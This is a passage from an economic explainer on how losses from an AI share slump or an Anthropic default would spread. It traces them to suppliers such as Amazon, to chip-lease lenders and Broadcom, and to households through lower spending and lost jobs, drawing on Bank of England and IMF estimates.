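SpaceX would earn $15 billion a year from Anthropic, about three times what it lost in 2025. If Anthropic could not pay, SpaceX's shares would probably fall too, so owning both would protect a saver less than it seemed to. Amazon could lose as a shareholder, supplier and lender. It has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and expires thirty months after the listing, according to capefearadvisors.

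These suppliers would lose less than the full value of their contracts. If Anthropic stopped buying, Amazon could rent the same computers to someone else and lose only the difference in price. In a general AI slump, though, other customers would also cut back, so the rent might be very low.

### Lenders to data centres

Lenders are owed repayment with interest but do not share in a company's growth, so they have no large paper gains to absorb a loss. A 50% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost them nothing as long as Anthropic kept paying its bills. If it stopped, they could lose money they lent.

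Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's computers and data centres. About $35 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Much of the debt was in place before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so lenders were relying on growth that had not happened yet. Forkast puts the chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which probably includes a further $36 billion deal that Forkast describes as preliminary.

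In the first of these deals, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for an SPV to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment gives the planned borrowing as $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Suppose Anthropic stops paying and the SPV can recover only 60% of the $35.5 billion, or $21.3 billion, by leasing or selling the chips to others. If the A1 lenders are first in line and the B lenders last, they would receive:

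| Notes | Lent | Recovered from the chips | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | $6 billion | None |
| A2 | $25 billion | $15.3 billion | $9.7 billion |
| B | $4.5 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |

Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to support the value of the senior notes under certain conditions, so it might have to pay some or all of the A2 lenders' $9.7 billion. That would protect the lenders, but Broadcom's shareholders, including savers in index funds, would bear the cost.

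AI companies issued about $450 billion of debt in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Bank of England figure cited in Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026). Large technology companies accounted for much of the borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank estimated in November that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, do not appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who would lose in a slump.

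Most of the largest borrowers have high credit ratings, and investors have readily bought their bonds. Loans that depend on a single data centre are riskier. The Bank of England noted in July that AI debt often runs for more than ten years, while a data centre may become outdated much sooner if it cannot support the newest chips. The building could then be worth much less than the loan. Scarcity has so far kept older chips in demand, so it is unclear how quickly they will lose value.

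### What households might stop buying

People tend to spend more when their shares rise, even if they do not sell any. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, reports in *Progress and peril* that the value of shares has more than doubled relative to income since 2010, which has supported household spending. A crash would lower spending.

Suppose households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If US households owned all of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI, a $2.6 trillion loss would reduce spending by $78 billion, about a third of a percent of the roughly $22 trillion they spend each year. The true effect would probably be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and billionaires who lose half their wealth may not cut their spending at all.

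A wider crash would reduce spending far more. If all listed US shares are worth $75 trillion and fall by 45%, the same calculation gives a cut of about $1 trillion, or nearly 5%. The IMF (2026) warned in January that even a modest fall in share prices could now have a sizable effect on consumption, because US shares were worth 226% of yearly output, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% drop would therefore erase wealth equal to 45% of a year's output, up from 26% in 2001.

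The IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to its main forecast. The estimate covers both business investment and household spending. The IMF also estimated that AI could raise global activity by 0.3% in 2026 if the expected productivity gains began to appear.

In July, the Bank of England modelled a much harsher scenario in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest over the rate on safe government debt. UK output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. The fall in share prices accounts for about 36% of that, and higher corporate borrowing costs account for about half. A British company with a £10 million loan at the higher rate would pay £350,000 more a year, even if it had no connection to AI.

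The Bank's staff judged that UK banks could withstand the shock because they had passed tests of more severe shocks. The staff also thought a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten the financial system directly. There was some support for this in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week, compared with $2.6 trillion in the example above, and the Bank saw little effect on other markets. But prices partly recovered within days, so households and companies had little time to change their plans.

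### Whether the losses would stay with the rich

Rich people own most shares, so they would bear most of the direct losses. If US households owned the three companies in the same proportions as they own shares generally, a 50% fall in the companies' value would cost the average household in the bottom half about $420 and the average household in the top 1% about $960,000. Actual ownership is probably even more concentrated, because founders, staff and private investors hold much of the stock.

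People without shares could still lose their income. If US workers each produce about $190,000 of output a year, a $78 billion cut in spending might eliminate around 400,000 jobs. This estimate ignores imports and any help from the government or central bank, so the actual number could be much lower, but it could also be much higher if the fall spread to other shares. A cook who earns $45,000 a year and is out of work for five months would lose $18,750 in wages, before any unemployment benefit.

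Cuts to construction might do more damage than cuts to household spending. According to the Bank of England, forecasters expect the five technology companies that spend the most on AI to invest over $1 trillion in 2028. A one-third cut would be about $330 billion. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose some of that work, and so would electricians and builders at American data centres.

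A slump would also benefit some people. Morningstar quotes the Bank of England as saying in November that borrowing for AI may be "contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates". If so, less borrowing could make mortgages cheaper. A family that owned no shares and kept its jobs might gain slightly, but one that relied on data centre construction for work could lose most of its income.
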